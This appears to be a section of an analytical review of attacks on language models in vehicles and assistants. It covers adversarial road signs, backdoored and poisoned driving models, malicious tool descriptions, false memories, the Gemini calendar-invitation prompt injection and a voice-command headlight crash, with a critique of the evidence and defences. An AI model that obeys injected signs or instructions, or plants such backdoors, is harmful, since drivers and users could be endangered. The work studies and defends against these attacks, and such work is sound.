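A physical test adds the effects of real paper, light and cameras. Burbano and colleagues placed a second robot in front of a small robotic car, so the correct decision was to stop. They then attached a printed sign to the second robot, or placed the sign to one side, to try to make the model tell the car to proceed.

| Test | Model | Wrong decision, no sign | Wrong decision, with sign | Success rate after allowing for errors without a sign |
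|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen driving photographs | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% | 82% |
| | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% | 27% |
| Small robot, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 87% |
| | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 45% |
| Small robot, sign to one side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% | 92% |
| | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% | 30% |

The printed signs worked at least as well as the signs edited into photographs, despite changes in light and position. The scene was also simpler, with one obstacle in a corridor and no other traffic. UC Santa Cruz describes a car driving autonomously through a university building, but the researchers calculated the paper's success rates by scoring the model's decision on each photograph taken with the car's camera. They did not report how often the car hit the robot in front.

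The comparison without an attack had no sign at all. A sheet with neutral text would have been a better control, because an unfamiliar object might confuse the model whatever text is on it. Such confusion is unlikely to explain the jump from 4% to more than 87% with GPT-4o, but it could explain some of the smaller increase with InternVL.

The most worrying result is an explanation in which GPT-4o described the robot ahead and noted that moving forward could lead to a collision. The model then took the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe and told the car to proceed. A monitor that checked only whether the model had noticed the obstacle would have missed this error.

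GPT-4o made a similar mistake with a driving photograph. It recognised a real stop sign and recommended stopping, but when the researchers added their own sign to the scene, it recommended turning left. The model apparently could not reliably decide which of the two signs had authority.

Burbano and colleagues tested general models without driving-specific training, so the results may not apply to a model such as Alpamayo or XPeng's VLA. Their attacker also knew the system instructions. This is a significant advantage, but real attackers may have it too, since Robey and colleagues got a commercial robot dog to output its system instructions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may resist such signs better. A carmaker would need to repeat the sign test on its own model.

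Ignoring all text in the scene would stop these attacks but make the car less safe, because drivers have to obey temporary signs, including ones held up by road workers. A car cannot check who printed these signs. Filters that clean up the image might remove a patch, but they could miss a misleading sign that looks ordinary. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the model has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to the situation. In their robot test, GPT-4o judged wrongly even though it had the information it needed.

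### From a changed answer to a crash

The success rates for signs and patches mostly measure how often a model gives a wrong answer. Burbano and colleagues ran one closed-loop experiment with a sign, in which a simulated drone had to choose between two rooftops for an emergency landing. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when the sign was present.

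This success rate is higher than the 71% on unseen landing images, so putting the model in control of a vehicle did not weaken the attack. But the experiment repeated one flight path over one pair of roofs. A landing also depends on a single choice, whereas a driving model makes a new decision several times a second.

The most informative closed-loop test on a driving model used corrupted text and unchanged camera images. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) added misspellings, scrambled words and irregular capitals to the written instructions for Nvidia's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. The corrupted text kept its original meaning, much like a bad transcript of a spoken command.

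An outsider could not normally edit these instructions. The study is still useful because it separately measured the model's written reasoning, the car's path and the resulting accidents.

The researchers first ran an open-loop test on 195 recorded scenes, trying up to 100 corrupted versions of the text for each. They counted an attack as successful if any version worked. For Alpamayo 1, the attacks changed some part of the reasoning in up to 89% of scenes but increased the average path error by more than a metre in only 34%. For Alpamayo 1.5, the figures were 63% and 12%.

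Changes in the reasoning were a poor predictor of collisions. When the attack changed Alpamayo 1's reasoning as a whole, 7.7% of the planned paths led to a collision, slightly fewer than the 8.6% without corruption. When the attack changed the path, collisions rose from 9.8% to 15.6%. For Alpamayo 1.5, they rose from zero to 10.7% when the path changed, but that is only two or three scenes. An attack may therefore make a model write something alarming with little effect on the car, or cause a dangerous change of path while the explanation still looks ordinary.

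The closed-loop test used 50 simulated drives. The researchers corrupted the text at random each time the model planned a path and did not search for the most harmful version. They counted a departure from the path if, for at least four steps in a row, the car was at least half a metre further from its recorded position than in a drive with clean text. This happened in 72% of drives with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5.

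Half a metre is not much. The measure compares positions at the same moment, so it also includes a car that is on the right path but slightly early or late. At 50 km/h, a car covers half a metre in 0.04 seconds. The results for larger distances are more informative:

| Extra distance from the recorded position | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 72% | 48% |
| 1 m | 58% | 34% |
| 2 m | 44% | 26% |
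| 3 m | 32% | 20% |

The simulator also varies from one run to the next. Teymoorianfard and colleagues allowed for this by subtracting the error of a drive with clean text, but they did not report how often two clean drives differ by half a metre. Some of the departures may therefore be due to this variation rather than the corrupted text.

Collisions increased much less. Alpamayo 1 had about three or four more in the 50 drives, or 6% to 8%. The car left its path in 36 drives, so there was roughly one additional collision for every ten of those drives. The researchers' analysis of the moments before each collision includes four for Alpamayo 1 and none for Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, and corrupting the text sometimes made this less frequent. With so few collisions, the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

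| Experiment | Changed answers or descriptions | Departures from the path | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues, driving photographs | 82% with GPT-4o, 51% with InternVL | Not measured | Not measured |
| Bin Jahlan and colleagues, recorded video | 46% to 97% of videos | Not measured | Not measured |
| Kong and colleagues, repainted car | 78% of planning tests | Not measured | Not measured |
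| Fernandez and colleagues, patches in CARLA | 68% to 82% of frames | Not reported | Not reported |
| Fernandez and colleagues, patches made for another model | 58% to 74% of frames | Not reported | Not reported |
| Burbano and colleagues, small robot | 88% to 93% with GPT-4o, 42% to 54% with InternVL | Not reported | Not reported |
| Teymoorianfard and colleagues, corrupted text | Reasoning changed in 40% to 62% of drives | 48% to 72% of drives | Three or four more in 50 drives with Alpamayo 1 |

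A carmaker cannot use the Alpamayo result to estimate how many of the successful attacks in the other experiments would lead to crashes. Random spelling errors push the car in no particular direction, so many of the departures were probably harmless. An attacker who uses a sign to make a car drive on when someone is in front of it is trying to cause a specific accident, so a much larger share of the successful attacks could end in a collision. A separate emergency braking system might prevent many of those collisions, but none of these experiments included one.

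## Experiments with poisoned data, tools and memory

Misleading signs and patches work on a model that nobody has tampered with. An attacker who can reach the model's training data, software tools or stored memory can set up a failure in advance and may have little to do on the road. A contractor who labels driving scenes could alter training data, a software supplier could alter a tool, and a passenger may be able to plant a false memory just by talking to the assistant.

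### How a backdoor passes ordinary tests

A model with a backdoor has learned from a mixture of normal examples and altered ones that contain the trigger. It can learn both because the trigger tells it which group an example belongs to, so its normal answers hardly change. Its measured accuracy is then:

accuracy = (1 − *q*) × *A*(clean) + *q* × *A*(trigger)

Here *q* is the share of test cases that contain the trigger, and the two *A* terms are the model's accuracy without and with it. In an ordinary test, *q* is close to zero. If the trigger occurs in one scene in 100,000, a test of 10,000 random scenes has a 90% chance of never including it. If one scene did include it, the resulting error would lower measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

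### Backdoors in driving models

Two studies showed that the method works on driving tasks, though the models they used are now long out of date. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained two vision-language models to recommend sudden braking or acceleration when a particular everyday object was in view. In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in three language models that chose manoeuvres from written descriptions of traffic. Some backdoors responded to an unusual phrase and others to a particular kind of scene.

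Later researchers looked for triggers that attract less attention. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added faint reflections to camera images and trained models to put a long, irrelevant passage before the answer. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined graffiti in the image with a question in another language to make the model produce text the attacker had chosen.

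| Study | Models | Altered share of training examples | Success with the trigger | False activations | Performance without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 | 50% | 57% to 90% | 0% to 3.7% | Within half a point of the clean LLaVA-1.5 on general picture questions |
| Jiao and colleagues, phrase | GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B, PaLM 2 | 7.5% was enough for two models | 100% | Not reported | Within 4 points of clean fine-tuning |
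| Jiao and colleagues, scene | The same three | Up to the attacker, who trains the model | 36% to 100% | 2% to 42% in similar scenes | 4 to 22 points below clean fine-tuning |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2-VL 2B, LLaMA-Adapter 7B | 10% | 0% to 46% | Not reported | Answers mostly still correct |
| Wang and colleagues | Two small models (235 and 769 million parameters) | 2.5% to 10% | 75% to 100% | 0% to 0.56% | Higher on some measures of wording, lower on others |

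These rates measure what the models wrote, not collisions. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark for robots, goes beyond text with a backdoor meant to make a vision-language-action model carry out a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker.

Ni and colleagues trained their models on digitally edited images, but the backdoor also worked on photographs of real objects, with success rates of 65% to 92% on LLaVA-1.5. They report using 25 photographs for each of two objects and 100 for a third. With 25 photographs, every success rate should be a multiple of 4%, but some of the rates reported for the first two objects are not, so these figures are only approximate. They also didn't report how an untampered model responded to the same objects. This matters for braking, since a careful driver might brake for something in the road, whereas sudden acceleration is much easier to attribute to the backdoor.

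#### False activations

The false activations in these studies may help carmakers find a backdoor on the first long test drive, even if an accuracy test missed it. At a rate of 0.3%, a model that makes two decisions a second, or 7,200 an hour, would recommend sudden acceleration for no reason about 22 times an hour.

Wang and colleagues report no false activations in most of their tests. But their figures for the smaller model are consistent with a sample of only about 190 cases without the trigger, and a backdoor that activates falsely in up to 1.6% of such cases could still produce none in a sample that small. The studies show that a backdoor can pass a test of written answers, but not that it would stay hidden over thousands of kilometres of driving.

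An attacker has less control over when a more general trigger works. Jiao and colleagues used a kind of scene as the trigger. On one dataset, PaLM 2 gave the planted response every time the trigger was present, but also in 42% of scenes that only resembled it. On another dataset, false activations fell to 2%, but the success rate fell to 36%.

#### Which triggers work

Graffiti contributed little to the attack by Wang and colleagues. Alone, it succeeded in an average of 30% of cases with the smaller model and 12% with the larger one, compared with 85% and 95% for the change of language alone. An attacker who could only paint a wall would therefore usually fail. In a driving system, the carmaker's software normally writes the questions, so the attacker would also need access to that software to change the language. In a voice assistant, the driver chooses the language, so an ordinary speaker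 of the trigger language could set off a backdoor that depended on language alone.

All these success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests the researchers used only about 20 triggered cases per test. If so, the true rate could be about 86% even where the measured rate was 100%.

The reflection attack mostly leaves the answer correct but makes it late. In one example, the average answer grew by about 30%, from 177 to 229 words. Liu and colleagues give no times in seconds, but if the shorter answer took three seconds, the longer one would take about 3.9, and a car at 100 km/h would travel another 25 metres. A car that waits for a 177-word answer before braking is already too slow, so the attack matters more for a system that normally gives short answers. Limiting the length would not solve the problem, because the irrelevant passage comes before the answer, which the limit might cut off.

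The backdoor also responded to reflections it had not been trained on. When the researchers trained it on the front camera and tested it on the rear one, its success rate only fell from 43% to 37%. Ordinary reflections might therefore set it off by accident, but the study doesn't report how often this happened.

#### Who could plant one

The attacker has the most access in the studies by Ni and colleagues and by Jiao and colleagues, because the attacker trains the whole model and passes it on. A carmaker would take this risk if it downloaded a stranger's adapted version of an open driving model. In a highway simulator, GPT-3.5 with the scene backdoor made the right decision in 78% of normal cases, compared with 100% after clean fine-tuning and 69% without fine-tuning. A carmaker that had only the original model for comparison would see an improvement and might prefer the tampered model.

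The attacks by Liu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues require altering only part of the training data, but they change the answers as well as the images. Someone who leaves an object beside the road, hoping that customers' cars will record it, can change only the images. The drivers in those recordings still respond normally, so the examples teach the model the correct behaviour. A contractor who writes or checks the answers is in a much better position to plant a backdoor.

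A carmaker can also buy a tampered component and connect it to a clean one. *BadDreamer* (2026) examines a design in which one model predicts the next images from the front camera and a separate module plans the car's path from that model's internal representation of the future. If the representation leaves out a pedestrian, even a clean planner will act on a false prediction.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

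It is hard to tell from the driving studies whether the share or the number of altered examples matters. When Liu and colleagues raised the altered share from 5% to 20% on LLaMA-Adapter, the success rate rose from under 3% to between 61% and 71%. The dataset stayed the same size, so the number of altered examples also quadrupled.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 text models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, which taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The larger models read proportionally more clean text, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of their training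 data.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. A larger training set therefore didn't weaken the attack, although researchers had assumed it would.

The models processed only text, and the planted behaviour, producing gibberish, was about as simple as possible, so the result doesn't show that 250 altered images could make a car accelerate towards a pedestrian. In a voice assistant, gibberish would probably produce an invalid tool call, which the software would reject. A dangerous driving decision has to fit the scene and the format the vehicle expects. Anthropic says that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the training data.

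Another experiment in the paper is more relevant to vehicles because it tested a backdoor in the models' guardrails. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that how practical such an attack would be is less well studied.

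### Checking the data and the model

Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from and who has changed it. It lets a carmaker exclude unknown sources and find other work by the contractor behind a suspicious example. The driving studies and the document study suggest very different chances of finding poisoned data by inspection.

If 2.5% of a driving dataset is altered, a random sample of 100 examples has a 92% chance of including at least one altered one, and a reviewer may well notice an answer that recommends accelerating towards a pedestrian. But the largest text model's training data would contain roughly 155 million documents if its clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, and a random sample of 10,000 would have only a 1.6% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned documents. Controlling the sources of web text is therefore much more promising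 than reading samples. Neither method helps a carmaker that buys a finished model without its training records.

Such a buyer can still train the model further on clean data. Ni and colleagues did this with up to 3,000 clean examples, and the success rate of one object trigger on LLaVA-1.5 fell as low as zero. They consider the method impractical for companies that rely on outside models, because it takes almost as much work as the original fine-tuning. But a carmaker that adapts an open model to its own cameras and roads has to do much of this work anyway.

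Clean training is less dependable as a general way to remove backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that it only slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and that the rate depended on how they had planted the backdoor. A carmaker that doesn't know the trigger also can't measure whether clean training has worked.

A trigger search tries many possible triggers and looks for a sudden change in behaviour. If a single object activates a backdoor 60% of the time, showing it to the model in five independent scenes will reveal the backdoor with 99% probability. Testing 1,000 objects this way takes 5,000 trials, which is easy to automate. If the trigger is a pair of those objects, the same search takes about 2.5 million trials. The search fails if the trigger isn't on the list or the tester doesn't recognise the planted behaviour. For example, a search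 for wrong answers would miss a correct answer that arrives late.

Jiao and colleagues tested a related defence, a filter that removes the most unusual words from the input while the model is in use. Removing ten words reduced the success of a phrase trigger from 100% to 24%, but lowered normal accuracy from 74% to 64% and took almost eight times as long. Against a scene trigger, the filter reduced success only from 78% to 76%, because a description of an ordinary scene contains no unusual words. Liu and colleagues suggest removing reflections from images and watching for unusually long answers, but tested neither.

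### Poisoned tools

An attacker can change what a driving system does without altering the training data or the model's weights. Many LLM-based systems choose software tools by reading short descriptions of them. In *FuncPoison*, Long and Li (2025) added malicious tools to the libraries of two driving systems, each made up of several LLM agents. One of them, AgentDriver, is among the systems that Song and colleagues attacked with false traffic data.

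The attackers wrote the tool descriptions so that the model would prefer the malicious tool, which then returned false information about the road. In AgentDriver, the perception agent called a normally described tool 18.3% of the time and the attackers' version 98% of the time. It passed the false result to the memory, reasoning and planning agents, which treated it as fact.

Long and Li count an attack as successful if the planned path leads to a collision or strays more than three metres from the path a human driver took. By that definition, both systems sometimes fail without an attack. The fourth column of the table allows for those failures in the same way as for the misleading signs.

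| System | Failures without attack | Failures under attack | Success rate after allowing for normal failures | Collisions without and with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDriver | 15.5% | 86.3% | 84% | 0.25% → 4.58% |
| AgentThink | 16.3% | 84.2% | 81% | 0.31% → 3.57% |

The paper's figure of over 86% therefore applies to only one of the two systems, but the attack works on both. Far fewer of the paths led to collisions. AgentDriver had about one additional collision for every 16 additional failures. The test used recorded drives, so a plan to stop in an empty road could count as a successful attack because the human driver had kept going. Such a stop might still be dangerous if another car was close behind.

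Long and Li tried eight defences on AgentDriver, most of them warnings, markers or other changes to the text the agents read. The best one reduced the failure rate only from 86.3% to 78.7%. These defences leave the malicious tool in the library and rely on the model to disregard it.

A digital signature can keep an altered tool out of the library. The carmaker uses a secret key to compute a code from the approved file, and the car does not load the file if the code no longer matches. The signature must cover the tool's description as well as its program, because editing a few sentences of the description can change which tool the model picks. Long and Li call for checks on where tools come from but did not test any.

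Whether an attacker could alter the library depends on how the carmaker builds it. If all the tools are in the carmaker's own signed software, the attacker needs access to its development or update systems. Malware has already reached some cars' dashboard computers through updates. Tools from outside companies, such as those for charging or parking, are probably easier to reach. A signature does not help if someone tampered with the tool before the carmaker signed it, or if an unaltered tool fetches data from a compromised server.

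### A false memory that passes the safety check

Stored memory may be the easiest of the three to reach, because an assistant is designed to store what people tell it. Eslami and Yu tested how one false entry affected a simple two-agent system that used Llama 3.1. A personal agent stored the driver's preferences and interpreted requests, and a driving agent turned its output into a target speed. The false entry suggested that a minor fault limited how fast the car should go.

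In eight written scenarios, the target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h, even when the journey was urgent. Every plan passed a fixed safety check outside the model. The experiment produced only target speeds and did not involve driving a real or simulated car.

The check failed to stop the attack because driving more slowly makes most of its rules, such as those on acceleration and the risk of collision, easier to satisfy. For example, a car that brakes at *a* metres per second squared from a speed of *v* needs this distance to stop:

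*d* = *v*² ÷ 2*a*

With firm braking of 6 m/s², the car needs about 41 metres to stop from 80 km/h and about 10 metres from 40 km/h. If the faster plan leaves enough room to stop, the slower one does too.

The check also keeps no record of earlier plans and doesn't receive the driver's request, so it can't detect that the car drove the same road at 80 km/h yesterday or that the driver is in a hurry. It tests whether a plan is physically and legally acceptable, but the false memory made the plan differ from what the driver wanted.

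The same rules would probably have stopped the opposite attack, a false memory that told the car to drive at 140 km/h in an 80 km/h zone, so the check limits the harm but doesn't remove it. If a lorry is travelling at 80 km/h and the car ahead is doing 40, a gap of 100 metres closes in nine seconds. A human driver would probably notice the low speed and override it, but a passenger in a driverless car might not be able to.

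Adding a minimum speed to the check would help only partly, because driving slowly is correct in fog, in a traffic jam or when the car really has a fault. The check would also have to cover the reason for the low speed and the source of that reason. A sensible rule would be to accept claims about the car's condition only from its own diagnostic system, never from a conversation or a message. The assistant could also tell the driver which stored entry had affected the speed and offer to delete it. Eslami and Yu recommend recording which memories, observations and tools influenced each plan, but they have not tested whether this catches false entries.

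Checking a system's memory for false statements would miss some attacks. Jiao and colleagues added factually correct entries containing a trigger phrase to a database of past driving situations. When the system retrieved one of these entries, the phrase activated a backdoor already present in the model. The attack worked in 95% to 100% of cases in the highway simulator, where the entries described a rare and specific scene, but in only 35.5% of cases on a second dataset, because the system often retrieved a different entry.

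This attack needs a tampered model as well as access to the database, so it is harder to carry out than planting one false sentence. The researchers also tried to dilute the poisoned entry with clean ones. PaLM 2 mostly behaved normally once two clean entries were added, but GPT-3.5 still followed the backdoor almost every time, even with ten clean entries.

False messages from outside the car can have the same effect as a false memory. In a second test, Eslami and Yu gave the driving agent falsified information from roadside equipment, such as a lower speed limit due to maintenance. The target speed fell from about 90 to 36 km/h on one road and from 45 to 9 km/h in a residential area. These plans also passed the safety check. The car could compare such a message with its map and camera data, and verify the sender's signature. It should also discard the message after leaving the area, because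 an assistant that stores the false limit in memory could keep driving too slowly long after the attack.

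## Evidence from vehicles and assistants in public use

There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. Researchers have hijacked Google's Gemini assistants on phones and computers, a driver in China crashed after a voice assistant switched off the headlights, and criminals have infected dashboard computers with conventional malware. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed malicious attack on a language model in a road vehicle.

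### Calendar invitations that hijacked Gemini

The most relevant test of released products dates from August 2025. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini's web and mobile applications and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. The attacker needed an ordinary computer and the victim's email address to send an email or calendar invitation with instructions in its title. The attack began when the victim asked the assistant about new messages or upcoming events.

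Gemini combined a coordinating model with separate agents for services such as Calendar and Google Home, which controls household appliances. Only the coordinator could launch an agent, so a hijacked calendar agent could not open a window by itself. But the coordinator received the calendar agent's output, including the title of the attacker's invitation, and followed the instructions in that title. In several demonstrations, the harmful action came only after the user's next reply, so the user would have had little reason to connect it with the invitation.

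The assistant read abuse aloud, deleted a calendar event, opened a window, and switched on a boiler and the lights. On Android phones it also opened a web page that revealed the user's approximate location, joined a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, and sent meeting titles to an outside server. David C's rule about lowering a model's privileges while it reads a stranger's text would have blocked most of these actions.

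The researchers rated the risks by combining the impact of an attack with its likelihood, using a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles.

| Outcome | Risk rating | Rating with the researchers' proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
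| Abusive speech, switching on the boiler or lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation planted in long-term memory | Low | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues say they rate 73% of the threats high or above, but ten of the 14 they list have that rating, which is 71%. They also describe no separate demonstration for three of the 14. They rely on someone else's earlier work for disinformation, and they present phishing and the worm as extensions of attacks they carried out.

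The likelihood score is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3: equipment, expertise, opportunity, prior knowledge, preparation time and how much the victim has to do. For most of the attacks it is:

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". The score reflects how easy an attack is to attempt. The researchers demonstrated that the attacks could work on released products, but they give no success rate.

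The ratings in the right-hand column are also estimates. The researchers assumed that an attacker facing all their proposed safeguards would need a cluster of processors, expert skills, inside knowledge and months of preparation. That lowers the score to 7 ÷ 6, or 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any factor would raise the score to 1.33, and the six outcomes rated medium would go back up to high.

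Google's fixes partly overlap with these proposals. After the researchers reported the attacks in February 2025, Google made the assistant ask for the user's approval before sensitive operations, including device control. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier that filters out malicious instructions. Google reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences were robust, but its response contains no success rates. Google also described the attacks as "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working.

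#### From the phone to the car

Gemini in the car can also read a driver's Gmail and Calendar, so the same kind of invitation could reach it there. But the car versions may not share the flaw. Nassi and colleagues tested none of them, Google has since changed both the defences and the models, and the tools differ. For example, the Zoom attack relied on Android's permission to launch other apps on the phone.

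A carmaker still has to find out whether its assistant can operate a vehicle function after reading outside content. Asking for approval may also protect a driver less well than it protects someone at a desk, because a driver in heavy traffic may say yes just to end the conversation.

Nassi and colleagues warn that an attacker could also put instructions in a public map listing, such as in the name of a restaurant, though they did not test this. The attacker would not need anyone's email address. Google advertises Gemini in cars for finding restaurants along a route, among other uses, so this attack would be worth testing.

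Nobody appears to have published a test of the Gemini attacks against an assistant built into a production car, though carmakers and their suppliers may well have run such tests privately.

### A voice command that switched off the headlights

On the night of 25 February 2026, a driver on a motorway in China asked a Lynk & Co Z20, an electric SUV, to turn off its reading lights. The headlights went out, the driver could not get them back on, and the car hit a guardrail. Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) reported the crash, and The Drive's *Driver crashes after unintentionally disabling headlights with a voice command* cites dashcam footage. According to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026), Mu Jun, a sales executive at Lynk & Co, confirmed that a voice command had wrongly switched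 off the headlights while the car was moving.

There was no attacker; the driver made a harmless request and the car did something else. There is also no good evidence that an LLM was responsible. CleanTechnica's *Cars Shouldn’t Control Critical Safety Systems With Chatbots* (2026) blames a "confused chatbot", but that is an opinion piece, and the manufacturer's published statements do not mention a language model. In Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026), the industry expert Zhang Xiang attributed the fault to voice recognition and control logic. That description would fit either an older system with a fixed list of commands or an LLM that picked the wrong tool.

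The crash is better evidence about the authority given to the assistant than about language models. The assistant could switch off the headlights of a car moving at speed in the dark, so a single misunderstanding was enough to cause the crash. A better model might have made the mistake less often, but with the same authority it could still have caused a crash.

By the day after the crash, Lynk & Co had responded with an over-the-air update that prevents the assistant from switching off the headlights while the car is moving, so drivers must do it by hand. This restriction works even if the assistant misunderstands the driver, and it should also work if an attacker hijacks the assistant.

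It does not solve the other problem, which was that the driver couldn't switch the lights back on. CleanTechnica reports that the assistant answered that the function was temporarily unavailable, and that the car had no physical headlight stalk. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* mentions owners' tests that suggest other brands may have similar faults, though such informal tests can't establish how common they are.

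### Conventional flaws in connected cars

Records of ordinary software flaws are far more common. In September 2026, Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology published an analysis of 413 reported flaws in automotive software. They took records covering January 2022 to September 2024 from the US National Vulnerability Database, checked them against other security sources, and sorted the flaws by affected software, severity and the stage of development at which each arose.

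Öz (2026), in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*, reports that about 150 of the flaws (36.2%) were in external applications. Chip systems and embedded software came next with 23.5%, followed by telematics, the equipment that records and transmits data about the car, with 14.8%. In Evertiq's *Forskare varnar* (2026), Basu says that the share in apps, websites and cloud services has tripled in ten years.

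The larger share for external software may partly reflect that carmakers now offer many more apps and online services, and that researchers can examine a website more cheaply than a car. It does not show that the computers inside cars have become safer. The shift is relevant to language models because many assistants run partly on remote servers and handle the same kind of personal data as these services. Evertiq cites a cloud service that left data from about 800,000 Volkswagen Group electric cars, including exact locations, accessible online for months.

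The 413 records contain almost no evidence about language models. Neither Öz nor Evertiq mentions an AI flaw among them, and Evertiq says only that AI assistants could pose a new risk if someone manipulates them into disclosing sensitive information. The records also end in September 2024, well before Gemini reached cars with Google built-in. Even a newer sample might miss many prompt injections, because a database entry usually describes a defect in a particular version of a program, and a model that follows a stranger's instruction may be running as its developer built it.

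A reported flaw has not necessarily been used in an attack. Öz notes that only 17 automotive-relevant flaws from the period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. If all 17 are among the 413, they make up about 4%. The share actually exploited could be higher, since the catalogue lists only flaws whose exploitation somebody noticed.

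#### Flaws confirmed on real cars

Wang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits*, confirmed every flaw on a real car. This excluded flaws that may appear in databases even though nobody could use them against a complete vehicle. Most of the data came from eight hacking competitions in China between January 2023 and April 2024, with 48 vehicles from 19 manufacturers. The contestants had no technical documentation. They first worked on a car they had permission to use, then had to repeat the attack on another car of the same model without legitimate access to it.

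The researchers confirmed 649 different flaws, 592 of them from the competitions, or about 12 per vehicle. The cloud platform accounted for 37.8% and the infotainment system, which runs navigation, entertainment and often the voice assistant, for 32.0%. The most common type, at 36.4%, was an authorisation flaw, in which a system fails to check properly whether someone is allowed to do what they ask. Few production cars had a language model at the time, so the competitions tested LLM security very little, but they show how many other ways into a car an attacker may have.

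#### From infotainment to the brakes

Carmakers have known for more than a decade that an attack on a car's infotainment system can reach its driving controls. In 2015 security researchers remotely broke into a Jeep Cherokee's infotainment system and interfered with its steering, accelerator and brakes. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to install a software fix.

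Newer cars can have similar weaknesses. Laskov's *Hacking infotainment systems in BYD and Lynk&Co cars* describes research published in November 2026 on two BYD models and one Lynk & Co model. The researchers manipulated driver-assistance functions by hacking only the infotainment operating system.

This evidence does not show that someone could control the brakes by sending a calendar invitation. In a conventional attack like the one on the Jeep, attackers take control of software and can use it to send commands the carmaker never intended to allow. Someone who hijacks an assistant can normally use only the tools the carmaker gave it. If those tools control only the heater and radio, the attacker would need a second, conventional flaw to control anything else. But the assistant in XPeng's cars has a tool for pulling over, so an attacker who hijacked it might be able to make the car pull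 over without a second flaw.

#### Malware in dashboard computers

The clearest case of criminals attacking car software in 2026 also involved the infotainment system. In August, TechRadar's *Hackers have found a new way into connected cars* reported that the security company Kaspersky had found malware on DoFun's Android head units, the computers behind the dashboard screen. Attackers had hijacked the legitimate update channel to install the malware, which ran without showing anything on the screen. Kaspersky described the attack as the first campaign tailored to head units.

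The malware accepted nine remote commands that let the attackers display unwanted adverts and commit advertising fraud. It also collected device details such as the name of the Wi-Fi network. DoFun says it has fixed the problem on most affected devices, but the number of infected cars is unknown. The report does not mention a language model or any interference with driving.

The attackers apparently wanted money and did not need to cause a crash to get it. A criminal who hijacked a car's assistant might likewise prefer to steal personal data or promote a fraudulent website, which most drivers would find much harder to notice than a sudden turn of the wheel.

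### What the absence of confirmed attacks can show

One reason for the lack of confirmed attacks is that the most exposed systems are new. Gemini's access to drivers' email and XPeng's second-generation driving model both arrived in autumn 2026, so attackers have had at most a few months to attack them.

Attackers may also have little to gain from targeting the model. Most production assistants control comfort functions, and there have been easier ways to steal or track a car. Wang, Ning and colleagues mention a flaw found in 2024 that let attackers control Kia vehicles remotely if they knew the licence plate number. As carmakers fix such flaws and give their assistants more authority, attacking the model will become more attractive.

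Some attacks may have happened without becoming public. Suppose there have been *n* attacks, and each independently has a probability *d* of somebody noticing it, identifying the cause and publishing it. The probability that the public record contains none of them is:

*P*(none) = (1 − *d*)^*n*

If *d*, the chance that an attack leaves a public record, is 50%, five attacks would leave no record only about 3% of the time, so the lack of reports would be fairly good evidence that there had been very few attacks. If *d* is 5%, 20 attacks would leave no record 36% of the time, and it would take 59 attacks to bring that chance below 5%. Nobody knows the value of *d*, and it surely depends on the type of attack.

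Crashes are hard to hide. The headlight failure in China became public within about a day, with video and an apology from the manufacturer. If attackers were already causing more than a few crashes through language models, at least one case would probably have been reported by now. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against quieter attacks, such as making an assistant send a driver's appointments to a stranger, because the driver may never find out.

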